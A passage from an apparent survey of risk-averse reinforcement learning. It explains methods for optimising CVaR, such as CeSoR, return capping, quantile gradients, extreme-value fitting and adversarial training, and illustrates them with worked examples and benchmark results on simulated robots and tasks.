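With α = 0.05, β = 0.2 and N = 400, the probability of escaping within a million updates is less than one in a million. Escape requires a batch with so few failures that they don't fill the tail, and a large batch is less likely to have a failure rate that far below average.

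### Lowering α while sampling harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk), starts training at α = 1 and lowers the tail level steadily to its target over the first 80% of training, whereas *EPOpt* switched from 1 to its target in a single step. In the maze, the level is about 0.53 after 100 updates and reaches 0.05 after 200. While the level is high, the tail includes successful runs as well as failures, so the gradient doesn't vanish.

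The drawback is that early training is almost risk-neutral and favours the short path. When the researchers only lowered α, the policy learned to reach the goal but didn't come to prefer the long path. CeSoR therefore also makes guards more common during training. It does this with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for simulating rare events. Each update in the maze has four steps:

1. Draw 80 runs from the original distribution and 320 from an adjusted one, which has its own guard frequency and average payment.
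2. Select the runs with the worst returns, at least 20% of the batch.
3. Set the adjusted guard frequency and payment to their weighted averages over the selected runs.
4. Update the policy on the runs that fall in the tail at the current level.

Oversampling guards would change the objective, so CeSoR uses importance weights to correct for this. A run's weight is the probability of its conditions under the original distribution divided by their probability under the adjusted one. Suppose the adjustment raises the guard frequency from 20% to 50% and does not change the payments. A run with a guard has weight 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and a run without one has weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Out of 100 runs, the 50 with a guard count as 20 and the other 50 count as 80, which restores the original proportions.

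If the adjusted distribution matched the tail exactly, every run would be informative. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient would then fall to at most α times its original value, which makes up for the data normally wasted when the tail is small. A sampler with only a few parameters usually can't match the tail that closely.

CeSoR also limits the weights to between 1/5 and 5 to keep training stable, so the correction is approximate. With exact weights, the sampler would reduce noise without changing the expected update. The lower limit gives the hardest runs more than their exact weight, which may partly explain why CeSoR learns cautious behavior while its tail level is still high.

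Only the combination of the sampler and the gradual change in α learned the long path. Without the gradual change, the sampler ignored successful runs just as the original method did. Starting from a policy trained on average return didn't help either, because that policy already tended to take the short path.

CeSoR also did well on two other tasks. In one, a driving game, a car has to follow an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader makes 20 random choices per run and brakes hard with a probability of 0.002 each time, so an emergency stop occurs in about 4% of runs. At the α = 0.01 used here, only four of the 400 runs in a batch count. CeSoR reduced the CVaR of cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral policy had. The policy trained with the plain CVaR gradient had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral policy.

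The other task was to allocate servers to user requests that occasionally surge. CeSoR learned to run five servers and add more during a surge, while the plain CVaR policy ran eight all the time.

CeSoR requires a simulator or data collection process whose conditions the designer can control. The designer also has to describe those conditions with a family of distributions, using parameters such as guard frequency and average payment.

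### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

In 2024, Yudong Luo and four colleagues proposed a method that works without control over the conditions. Its policy mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. The risk-neutral part can learn from all the data, so the few tail runs are needed only for learning where to act differently.

This works best when caution and average performance call for the same action in most states. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, tested a case where they conflict. Their simulated lunar lander earns a random bonus for landing on the right, with a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation of 100. Landing there therefore gives a higher average return but a lower CVaR at α = 0.2. The mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy.

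### Capping the return of good runs

Mead and colleagues' method keeps every run but caps the returns. In terms of losses, a run that loses less than t counts as losing t. If t is the VaR of the policy with the lowest CVaR, minimising the average of these adjusted losses also minimises CVaR.

The result follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's function, which one can rewrite as

$$t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,0)\big]=t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L,t)\big]-t\Big).$$

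When t is fixed at the best policy's VaR, the choice of policy affects the function only through E[max(L, t)], the average adjusted loss. For every policy, the function is at least as large as that policy's CVaR, and for the best policy the two are equal. So any policy that minimises the average adjusted loss has the best possible CVaR.

Capping solves both of the maze's problems. Suppose seven of ten runs wander and lose 32 points, while three take the long path and lose 4. At α = 0.2, VaR is 32 and the ordinary CVaR gradient is zero. With t = 4, the average adjusted loss is 23.6. The three long-path runs do 19.6 points better than this average, so the update makes their actions more likely. A lucky run on the short path that gains 10 points also counts as losing 4, so it scores no better than the long path.

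The adjusted objective is an ordinary average, so standard algorithms such as PPO can optimise it with their usual baselines. Each step's reward becomes the change in the capped running total.

The cap t depends on the best policy, which is unknown before training. Mead and colleagues therefore estimate it during training, moving it part of the way towards the current policy's VaR after each batch. They also set a minimum, because an early policy's VaR can be so poor that the returns in its tail are all equal. The CVaR of any known policy, expressed as a return, is a safe minimum because it can't exceed the best achievable CVaR, which can't exceed the best policy's VaR. They usually set the minimum slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

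On a harder version of the guarded maze, without the 32-point limit on step penalties, all six training runs with capping learned the long path at α = 0.05. A version of PPO that updates only on the worst runs learned it in two of six training runs, took the short path in one and never reached the goal in three. The plain CVaR gradient never reached the goal.

In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each bet, training with the plain CVaR gradient produced a policy that bet almost nothing, while capping produced one with a better CVaR. On a route-planning task, capping and the PPO version performed about equally well, except that two of the eight PPO runs never reached the goal.

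Results depended on the minimum cap, and the best setting differed between tasks. On the lander, the do-nothing minimum didn't reliably produce a good policy. Mead and colleagues had to set the minimum to the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy instead, and training that policy took another 400,000 simulation steps. In the mazes, a minimum equal to the theoretically correct cap did worse than a lower one, because training settled on the short path before finding the long one. Mead and colleagues suggest that a low cap helps in the mazes because it gives no extra reward for a shorter route once the return is above the cap.

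### Adding gradients from quantiles

Luo and Delage avoid the need for a cap by optimising a weighted sum of CVaR and the average of VaR over the tail. The two terms are equal by definition, so the objective is unchanged, but their gradients can come from different data. The CVaR term uses the tail runs, while the VaR term uses every step of every run.

The quantile term uses a network that predicts ten quantiles of the future return from each state. At the start of a run, the algorithm draws a level between 0 and α and takes the predicted return at that level as its target. If the target is −10 and the first step gives a reward of −1, the remaining target is −9. The algorithm then finds the lowest level at which the next state's predicted return is at least −9, and repeats this update after each step. It can therefore identify which quantile matters at each step, even in a run that ends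 well.

Each action gets a score based on whether the outcome meets the target. In the simplest version, an action at level 0.1 scores 0.1 if the outcome meets the target and −0.9 if it falls short. Successful runs therefore contribute to learning, and learning no longer stops when the worst runs tie.

The quantile term's weight stayed at 0.5 throughout training in the maze. On the other two tasks, it started at 0.5 and later dropped to zero, so training finished with only the ordinary CVaR gradient. Luo and Delage have no proof that the quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

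### Five methods on three noisy tasks

Luo and Delage compared their method with four others on tasks where random rewards make one region risky:

- In the maze, each step costs 1 point and the goal earns 10. The shortest path crosses a cell that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 30. The tail level is 0.1.
- The lunar lander receives noise with a standard deviation of 100 if it lands on the right. The tail level is 0.2.
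- The pendulum earns 1 point for each step it stays upright. Moving its cart past a line on the right adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 at every step. The tail level is 0.2.

Each update used only 20 runs, so the tail held two runs in the maze and four in the other tasks. Luo and Delage trained every method with ten training seeds. They left out CeSoR because it requires control over the randomness. One baseline, predictive CVaR policy gradient, reweights rewards by the predicted probability that a run will end in the tail.

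| Method | Maze | Lunar lander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | Failed because of ties in the tail | Learned slowly | Cautious but slow to learn |
| Predictive CVaR gradient | Improved at first, then failed | Failed | High return, but often entered the noisy region |
| Policy mixing | Not tested | Barely better than the plain gradient | Faster than the plain gradient but slower than the rest |
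| Return capping | High return, but some seeds took the risky path | High return, but didn't always land on the left | High return, but often entered the noisy region |
| Quantile gradients | Learned the safe path quickly | Landed on the left almost every time | High return and cautious |

Quantile gradients were the only method to succeed on all three tasks, but the comparison with return capping has limits. Return capping needs the VaR of the best policy, which is usually unknown but was known in the maze. On the other tasks, Luo and Delage chose a fixed cap from four candidates instead of estimating it during training. Even the correct cap may have hurt performance in the maze, since Mead and colleagues had found that a high cap can lead the policy to take the risky path.

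The noise on the lander and the pendulum also averages zero, so a policy can avoid it without lowering its average return. Mead and colleagues had added their 70-point bonus to the lander for this reason. The two tasks therefore test whether a method can learn from few runs to avoid noise, but they reveal little about how it handles a trade-off between the average and the tail.

### Oversampling hard tasks without changing the objective

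When lasting conditions such as a robot's mass explain most of the bad results, training can concentrate on the hard settings. Researchers often call each setting a task. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to meta-reinforcement learning, where a policy has a few episodes to adapt to each new task. The objective is the CVaR, across tasks, of the average return within each task.

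RoML (robust meta reinforcement learning) uses the cross-entropy method to find hard tasks and sample them more often, then trains the policy on all the sampled runs. It uses importance weights to estimate where the tail begins and to update the sampler, but not to update the policy. The policy therefore minimises CVaR only if the sampled tasks match the tail of the original distribution.

For example, suppose heavy torsos make up 10% of tasks and have an average loss of 8, while other tasks have an average loss of 2. CVaR at α = 0.1 is 8. If the sampler draws heavy torsos 70% of the time, the unweighted average is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, which is the CVaR at about α = 0.14. A sampler that drew only the heaviest torsos would make the objective stricter than intended.

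To keep the original objective, the algorithm has to weight each task by its original probability divided by its sampling probability, and leave out tasks that aren't in the tail. In this example, a heavy torso gets a weight of 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, and the other tasks get zero. Dividing the weighted sum by α then gives (0.7 × (0.1/0.7) × 8)/0.1 = 8.

In all 18 comparisons on simulated robots (α = 0.05, 30 training seeds each), RoML's unweighted version still had a better CVaR than the standard algorithm it extended. The gain was large on a half-cheetah with varying mass, where CVaR rose from 1072 to 1259, but negligible on an ant with a varying body, where it rose from 1365 to 1368. The average return also improved in five of the 18 comparisons, so practice on hard tasks sometimes helped overall.

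Keeping only the worst tasks in each batch failed on all the cheetah tasks even after long training, possibly because the remaining batch was too small. On the half-cheetah with varying mass, this method gave a CVaR of 38.

The sampler's family of distributions limits which tasks it can find. If very light and very heavy torsos both cause falls, a distribution with a single peak can't concentrate on both.

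Wen and colleagues' version of model predictive task sampling predicts each candidate task's loss instead of running the task. A transformer makes the predictions from the latest batch of tasks and their losses, and the policy trains on the candidates with the highest predicted losses. In robot training, the update is an average over the selected tasks, with no importance weights. If the predictions ranked the tasks perfectly, selecting the top 10 from a random pool of 100 would approximate CVaR at α = 0.1. Ranking errors put easier tasks in the batch and leave out some of the hardest.

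Wen and colleagues tested their method on five robotic control problems with ten runs each. On a lunar lander with varying engine strength, its average return over the worst 10% of tasks was 266, compared with 186 for uniform sampling and 252 for an earlier predictive sampler. The method ranked first on this measure in four of the five problems and second in the other. In a timing test on a simulated walker, it took 8% longer than uniform sampling.

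### Fitting a distribution to extreme losses

At α = 0.001, even 50,000 runs leave only 50 in the tail. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, estimate such an extreme CVaR from a larger set of moderately bad runs. Extreme value theory shows that, for many distributions, losses above a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The method fits this distribution to the losses above a threshold u and extrapolates:

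$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right],\qquad s=\frac{P(L>u)}{\alpha}.$$

Here σ sets the scale of the excess losses, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. Suppose 5% of runs lose more than u = 10, with σ = 2 and ξ = 0.2. At α = 0.001, s is 50 and the estimated CVaR is about 27. With 10,000 runs, the fit uses 500, although only ten are in the worst 0.1%. However, the estimate is sensitive to ξ, and raising ξ to 0.3 increases the estimate to 34.

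The algorithm tests 20 thresholds, from the cutoff for the worst 20% of runs to that for the worst 1%, to find one above which the Pareto distribution fits acceptably. If none does, it uses the ordinary CVaR estimate. It calculates σ and ξ from the mean and variance of the excess losses, so the gradient can pass through the formula to the policy's weights. This works only if the losses change smoothly with those weights. An earlier version needed a separate evaluation for every weight, which is impractical for a neural network.

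The method also assumes that the Pareto shape holds far beyond most of the observed losses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out that passing the goodness-of-fit test doesn't prove this. Their implementation also sets negative values of ξ to zero, which excludes tails with a maximum possible loss. A hopper on a 20-metre course can stop at most 20 metres short, so the method could overestimate its CVaR.

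The method was tested on hedging a call option. The option's seller owes the buyer any amount by which the share price ends above an agreed level, and trades the share to offset that debt. In the simulation, the price starts at 100, the agreed level is 140 and the seller trades daily for 63 days. Sudden jumps, mostly upwards, occur in about one price path in 40. Both policies had the same network and training data, and minimised CVaR at α = 0.001. The figures are hedging errors, so lower is better.

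| Test paths | Measure | Ordinary CVaR | Extreme-value fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary paths | Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 100,000 ordinary paths | 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| 100,000 ordinary paths | Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| 3,000 extreme paths | Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 3,000 extreme paths | 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| 3,000 extreme paths | Maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On the extreme paths, where the option's payoff is in its top 0.1%, the policy trained with the fitted distribution had a 43% lower mean error. Its mean error stayed lower with training sets ranging from 50,000 to 400,000 paths.

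These results don't show a lower CVaR, because the payoff defines which paths count as extreme, and a policy's worst losses may occur on other paths. In a separate test with four training runs per method, Pérez Mendoza and Godin measured CVaR at α = 0.001 directly. The extreme-value fit lowered CVaR faster and more consistently during roughly the first 15 passes through the data, but the two methods were about equal after 20.

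### Choosing a remedy

| Situation | Remedy | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most early runs fail in the same way, and the designer controls the simulator's conditions | Lower α gradually and oversample hard conditions | A family of distributions for the conditions, and importance weights | The policy settles on risky behaviour while α is high |
| Cautious and risk-neutral policies would act alike in most states | Policy mixing | A good risk-neutral policy | The mixture copies the risk-neutral policy where the two conflict |
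| The designer can't control the randomness but can estimate a good tail return | Return capping | A cap, or a minimum from which to estimate one | A badly chosen cap leads to the wrong policy |
| The designer can't control the randomness and has no such estimate | Quantile gradients | A network that predicts quantiles of future return | No proof of convergence for the quantile updates |
| Lasting conditions cause most of the bad results | Hard-task sampling | Control over which tasks to train on | The objective changes if the sampled tasks don't match the tail |
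| α is so small that even large batches have few tail runs | Extreme-value fitting | Losses that change smoothly with the policy, and a Pareto-shaped tail | The extrapolation is wrong if the tail has another shape |

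## Handling risk over a whole episode

Standard reinforcement learning relies on dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an episode. It finds the best last action in each state, then the best action before that, and so on. This works for the expected total loss because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Loss already incurred adds the same constant to every remaining option, so it can't change which option is best.

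The CVaR of an episode's total loss, called static CVaR, generally can't be optimised this way. Whether a later loss ends up in the tail depends on the losses before it, so the best action can also depend on those earlier losses.

### A delivery in two legs

Suppose a delivery robot's loss is its total delay in minutes. On the first leg, traffic causes a delay of 0 or 6 minutes with equal probability. On the second leg, the robot chooses between a main road, which always adds 3 minutes, and a shortcut, which adds nothing with probability 0.8 and 10 minutes with probability 0.2. The tail level is 0.5.

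| After a delay of 0 | After a delay of 6 | Mean | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | Main road | 6 | 9 |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 5 | 8.8 |
| Shortcut | Main road | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Main road | Shortcut | 5.5 | 8 |

The shortcut adds 2 minutes on average and the main road adds 3, so taking the shortcut gives the lower mean delay whatever happened on the first leg. Static CVaR is lowest when the robot takes the main road after a good start and the shortcut after a bad one. After a bad start, the run is already in the worst half, so only the average further delay matters. After a good start, the main road keeps the run out of the worst half, while the shortcut might put it there.

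The best plan is also inconsistent over time. If the robot recalculates CVaR at α = 0.5 for the remaining delay alone after a bad first leg, the main road has a CVaR of 3 and the shortcut has a CVaR of 4, so the robot would switch to the main road and abandon the plan that was best at the start.

### Adding the running loss to the state

In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed how to reduce the problem to an ordinary one. Their solution builds on Rockafellar and Uryasev's function, t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α, and has three steps:

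1. Fix the threshold t.
2. Add the running loss to the state, or equivalently the remaining allowance, which is t minus the loss so far. Then use dynamic programming to minimise the expected excess over t.
3. Repeat for other values of t and keep the one with the lowest value of the function.

With t = 5, the robot has an allowance of 5 minutes after a good first leg. The main road never exceeds it, while the shortcut exceeds it by 5 minutes with probability 0.2, so its expected excess is 1 minute. After a bad first leg, the robot is already 1 minute over, so the expected excess is 4 minutes on the main road and 3 on the shortcut. The average excess is lowest, at 1.5 minutes, if the robot takes the main road after a good first leg and the shortcut after a bad one. The function then equals 5 + 1.5/0.5 = 8.

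| Threshold t | After a delay of 0 | After a delay of 6 | Value of the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shortcut | Shortcut | 10 |
| 5 | Main road | Shortcut | 8 |
| 9 | Main road | Main road | 9 |

The search finds the best policy, which has a CVaR of 8. But the running loss is continuous and has no natural upper limit, so the algorithm has many more states to cover.

### Applying CVaR at every step

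Another way to make dynamic programming work is to change the objective. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) derives step-by-step equations for "Markov risk measures", which reapply a risk measure at each stage. With CVaR, the algorithm computes the CVaR of the last step's loss, adds it to the loss of the step before, takes the CVaR of that sum, and continues back to the start.

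This objective is consistent over time, and its best action doesn't depend on past losses. In the delivery example, the second leg's CVaR is 3 on the main road and 4 on the shortcut, so the robot always takes the main road. Per-step CVaR is 9 for that policy and 10 for the policy with the best static CVaR. The robot's static CVaR is then 9, worse than the 8.8 it would get by ignoring risk and always taking the shortcut.

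The gap between static and per-step CVaR can grow with the length of the episode. Suppose each of 1,000 steps has an independent 10% chance of a loss of 1. At α = 0.1, static CVaR is about 117. Per-step CVaR is 1,000, because it treats the loss as certain at every step.

For systems that have no episodes, *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) minimises the CVaR of a single period's cost once the system has settled down. This criterion doesn't distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters of them.

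### Tracking the tail level instead

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, kept static CVaR but replaced the running loss with a number between 0 and 1. They started from a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler, which for a fixed policy is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\max_{w}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,w(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha w(s')}(L\mid s'),\qquad 0\le w\le\frac1\alpha,\quad \sum_{s'}p(s')\,w(s')=1 .$$

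Here s′ is the next state, p is its probability and w is the reweighting from the dual form of CVaR. The tail level changes from α to αw(s′) on arrival in s′. For the best delivery policy, the worst reweighting doubles the probability of a bad first leg from 0.5 to 1. After a bad first leg, the tail level becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1, so CVaR is the plain mean, 8 minutes.

To optimise the policy, Chow and colleagues chose the best action separately for each state and tail level. They calculated values at 21 tail levels and interpolated between them. The tail level is bounded, so it is easier to put on a grid than the running loss. Chow and colleagues believed that one calculation would give the best policy for every starting α.

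The test used a map of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 5% chance of going astray. Policies were computed on the original map, then tested in 400 simulated runs with the obstacles shifted at random. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 runs, and the policy with α = 0.11 failed in five. The average cost of successful runs was only slightly higher with α = 0.11, at 18.9 compared with 18.1 for the risk-neutral policy.

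### Where the decomposition fails

Eight years later, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this optimisation method can give the wrong answer however fine the grid of tail levels. In their one-decision counterexample, an agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 pays 10. In state 1, the agent can accept 0 or gamble, winning 100 with probability 0.6 and losing 50 with probability 0.4. These payoffs are returns, so the relevant tail is the lower one.

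At α = 0.5, the CVaR is 0 for accepting 0 and −14 for gambling. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error arises because the decomposition reverses the order of the choices. A real policy commits to an action in state 1, and CVaR then applies the worst reweighting for that action. If the agent accepts 0, the worst reweighting makes state 1 certain. In the decomposition, the action can change with the reweighting, which no real policy can do. If state 1 becomes certain, the tail level there is 1 and the chosen action switches to the gamble, which is worth 40 on average. If the reweighted probability of state 1 is 0.4, the chosen action is to accept 0 and the total is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. The lowest total, 4, occurs at a probability of 0.6.

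Several later methods relied on the same step, including Rigter and colleagues' planner for problems like the automated taxi. Because that step fails, these methods lose their guarantee of optimality, but this doesn't invalidate measured results such as the drop from more than 120 failures to five.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the error to policies whose actions depend on the tracked tail level. The calculation may assign one level to a state when the true worst case requires another. If the policy would act differently at the two levels, the calculation can evaluate behaviour that never occurs. In one of their examples, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same tracked level, 0.5, but each requires a different action there. No single policy of this kind can be best for every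 α, so they recommend training a separate policy for each one.

Much of the theory remains valid:

- The decomposition is exact for evaluating a fixed policy that doesn't use the tracked tail level.
- For policies that do use it, the calculated value can only be too optimistic. In terms of returns, it is never below the true CVaR.
- Bäuerle and Ott's running-loss method is unaffected, because it doesn't reverse the order of the choices.
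- A similar decomposition works for optimising VaR, as Hau and colleagues proved.

### Predictive CVaR Q-learning

The running-loss method is correct but learns slowly from samples. It scores a run only by its final excess over t, which is zero in roughly a share 1 − α of runs. Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, spread this signal over the steps of the episode. Q-learning is a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state, and they replace that value with two predictions. In terms of losses, these are:

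- g, the probability that the run will end in the tail, meaning that its remaining loss will exceed the allowance y;
- f, the expected remaining loss, counting only runs that end in the tail.

The expected excess is f − gy, and the policy picks the action that minimizes it. After a good first leg, the delivery robot has y = 5. For the shortcut, g = 0.2 and f = 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the expected excess is 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1, as before.

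After a step with loss ℓ, the new allowance is y − ℓ, and the predictions satisfy

$$g=\mathbb{E}[g'],\qquad f=\mathbb{E}[f'+g'\ell],$$

where g′ and f′ are the predictions at the next step. Each loss counts immediately, in proportion to the probability that the run will end in the tail. The proof assumes that the remaining loss has a continuous distribution, without ties.

The algorithm also varies the starting allowance at random during training, so the agent tries both bolder and more cautious behaviour. This is meant to counter the blindness to success that Greenberg and colleagues described. The algorithm periodically searches a grid for the best threshold.

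Kim and Min tested the method on a small decision tree with a normally distributed first reward and two later chances to leave a risky path for a safe one. At α = 0.1, the best policy takes the first exit if the first reward is −0.2 or less, and the second if the total so far is 1.1 or less. A bad start makes this policy more cautious, the opposite of the delivery example, where the robot's bad start had already used up its allowance. A good start leaves enough margin for the risky path to be worth taking.

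| Task | Risk-neutral policy | Predictive CVaR Q-learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid with obstacles | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The figures are CVaRs of return, so higher is better. The method was nearly optimal on the tree but closed only half the gap on the grid. Q-learning with the final excess as its only signal was less stable on both tasks. On the grid, the new method had to start from a risk-neutral policy; otherwise it converged to a poor route, even with the varied allowance. Both tasks were small enough to store predictions in a table, so the results don't show how well the method works with neural networks.

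### Policies without memory of past loss

Many practical methods omit the extra state and search for policies that depend only on the current observation. Such policies can be suboptimal, but Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, accept the restriction because they typically achieve a good CVaR in practice. In the delivery example, the best policy without memory always takes the shortcut and has a CVaR of 8.8, compared with 8 for the best policy overall. Choosing between the roads at random doesn't improve on 8.8.

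The restriction reduces performance less when the observation already reflects past loss. For example, a robot with a clock and a timetable can detect that it is late.

### An adversary with one budget for the episode

Chow and colleagues also proved that static CVaR equals the expected loss against an adversary that changes the probabilities of the next state. At each step the adversary multiplies these probabilities by factors of its choice, but the results must sum to 1, and the product of the factors along any path through the episode can't exceed 1/α. The equivalence concerns a fixed policy, so the failure of the decomposition doesn't affect it. It is exact when the policy is deterministic and the adversary can take earlier events into account.

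At α = 0.5, the adversary's budget is 2. Against the delivery policy with the best static CVaR, the adversary uses the whole budget to make the bad first leg certain. The shortcut so keeps its ordinary 20% chance of a 10-minute delay, and the expected delay is 6 + 2 = 8 minutes.

If the robot always takes the shortcut, the adversary does better by splitting its budget between the first leg and the shortcut. It raises the probability of a bad first leg from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 1.6. After a bad first leg, a factor of 2/1.6 = 1.25 remains, which raises the probability of a slow shortcut from 0.2 to 0.25. The probability of a good first leg falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a factor of 0.4, so a factor of 2/0.4 = 5 remains after a good first leg, enough to make a slow shortcut certain. The expected delay is 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.8, which matches the table.

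Per-step CVaR corresponds to an adversary that gets a new budget of 2 at every step. It can make the bad first leg certain and still double the chance of a slow shortcut, which gives 6 + 4 = 10. Chow and colleagues call this kind of objective very conservative because the worst can happen at every step.

The equivalence doesn't fully explain the obstacle test results, because reweighting can't produce collisions that were impossible on the original map. The low failure count in that test is evidence that keeping a wide margin around obstacles helps more generally.

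### Training against a learned adversary

Godbout and colleagues' method, ACReL (adversarial CVaR reinforcement learning), turns this equivalence into a game between two neural networks. The agent chooses actions to maximise return. The adversary observes its remaining budget and the probabilities of the next state, then chooses the factors to minimise return. After each step, the algorithm divides the remaining budget by the factor applied to the state that occurred. Both networks optimise an ordinary average, so PPO can train them. The algorithm updates the adversary twice for each agent update.

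The agent has the best possible CVaR at the game's equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The agent's CVaR gets closer to this optimum as the two networks approach equilibrium. The proof that training reaches the equilibrium assumes convexity, which doesn't hold for neural networks.

Godbout and colleagues tested ACReL on a grid where the shortest route to the goal runs beside lava and 10% of moves are random. They trained ten agents at each of three tail levels, α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01, which correspond to budgets of 1, 25 and 100. Routes moved away from the lava as α fell, as intended. At α = 0.04, ACReL's routes were closer to the optimal one than those of a standard method that predicts the distribution of returns. At the other two levels, both methods were slightly too cautious. Some runs of each method still had poor policies after five million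 steps.

The adversary used most of its budget at the start, where the agent is near the lava. In the safe middle of the grid, it made random moves less likely, which saved budget for the area near the goal. If the adversary had a new limit at every step, it would gain nothing by saving.

ACReL's guarantee requires a simulator that lets the adversary read and change the probabilities of the next state. That is easy in a grid world, but many physics simulators return only the next state.

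### Generating bad trajectories

Foffano and colleagues avoid this requirement with their diffusion model of whole trajectories. Their method, AD-RRL (adversarial diffusion for robust reinforcement learning), repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy in the real environment or simulator.
2. Train the diffusion model on the recorded trajectories, and a second network to predict their returns.
3. Generate new trajectories from noise, nudging each denoising step towards a lower predicted return.
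4. Update the policy on the generated trajectories.

AD-RRL limits the size of the nudges with a budget of 1/α, which it divides equally among the denoising steps rather than the time steps of the episode. With α = 0.1 and 100 denoising steps, each step gets a factor of 10^(1/100), or about 1.023. The nudges rely on a smooth approximation of the tail, in which a trajectory's chance of belonging to the tail falls exponentially as its return rises. The generated trajectories are therefore biased towards the tail but do not match it exactly.

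Foffano and colleagues trained policies on five simulated robot tasks with fixed physics, then tested them after changing properties such as mass, friction and gravity. AD-RRL had a higher average return than the alternatives in most of these tests, although it deteriorated under some extreme changes. The table gives average returns under the original physics for three of the tasks. PolyGRAD is the diffusion method that AD-RRL extends by adding adversarial nudges.

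| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3280 | 4126 | 4358 |
| PolyGRAD | 3347 | 3879 | 3489 |
| CPPO | 2596 | 2173 | 2164 |
| PPO | 2999 | 2408 | 1894 |

The comparison with PolyGRAD is the most informative, because the other methods don't use a diffusion model. The nudges helped on the walker but made no clear difference on the hopper or half-cheetah, where the gaps were small relative to the standard errors. AD-RRL's advantage over PolyGRAD was clearer under changed physics. These results are all average returns, so they support robustness to changed physics but don't show that AD-RRL improved CVaR.

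### When a practitioner can ignore all this

A team that draws a perturbation seed at the start of each run and adjusts the weights of one fixed network doesn't need any of these decompositions. Each run produces one total loss, and the CVaR policy gradient ranks those totals after the runs finish, so it already targets static CVaR.

If the best behaviour is likely to depend on past loss, adding the running loss to the network's inputs means it can learn to act differently after a bad start. The gradient formula stays the same.

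The same difficulty arises when an algorithm chooses each action by the CVaR of future loss from the current state, as Automatic Risk Adaptation does. With α fixed at 0.5, such an algorithm would always send the delivery robot along the main road, which gives a static CVaR of 9. A team using this kind of method should therefore compute the CVaR of total losses over whole runs and compare it with a risk-neutral policy's.

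## Results on robots and vehicles

Most controllers trained with a tail objective have run only in simulation. The hardware results come mainly from four-legged robots and one small car, and they rarely separate the effect of CVaR from other changes to training.

### Early work

*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) applied CVaR to imitation learning, in which a policy learns from an expert's recorded runs instead of a reward. The standard method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and trains the policy to make them harder to distinguish. GAIL policies had more very bad runs than the expert on most tasks. RAIL adds a CVaR penalty based on the second network's scores for each run, with α = 0.1 and a weight between 0.25 and 0.75.

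RAIL had better worst-case returns than GAIL on all five simulated robots, whose physics did not vary. Average return over the worst tenth of runs rose from 1,348 to 3,728 on a hopper and from 1,299 to 4,640 on a humanoid, though each average covers only five of 50 runs. Santara and colleagues show the average over all runs only in training curves, where RAIL converged about as fast as GAIL.

Later methods mostly estimate the tail with a critic, a network that predicts the distribution of future returns from a state and action. After each step, training adds the reward just received to the returns predicted from the next state, and moves the earlier prediction towards the result. Information about a fall thus spreads back to the states that led to it. The CVaR for a state and action is the average of the worst fraction α of the predicted returns, and the policy learns to choose actions with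 a higher CVaR.

Suppose a car takes a bend at full speed. It earns a reward of 50 with probability 0.95 and rolls over, earning 0, with probability 0.05. The mean is 47.5, but at α = 0.1 rollovers make up half of the worst 10% of outcomes, so CVaR is 25. If slowing down always earns 45, it has a lower mean but a higher CVaR.

If the critic can't detect the car's mass, its predictions spread out to cover light and heavy cars, so this CVaR reflects a lasting condition. When the critic can detect the mass, most of the remaining spread comes from chance.

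Singh and colleagues trained three simulated walking robots with such a critic and added motor noise only at test time. On one two-legged walker, every risk-averse policy outperformed the risk-neutral one at all four noise levels, including zero. They plotted the returns but did not report CVaR values.

### A small car that learned outdoors

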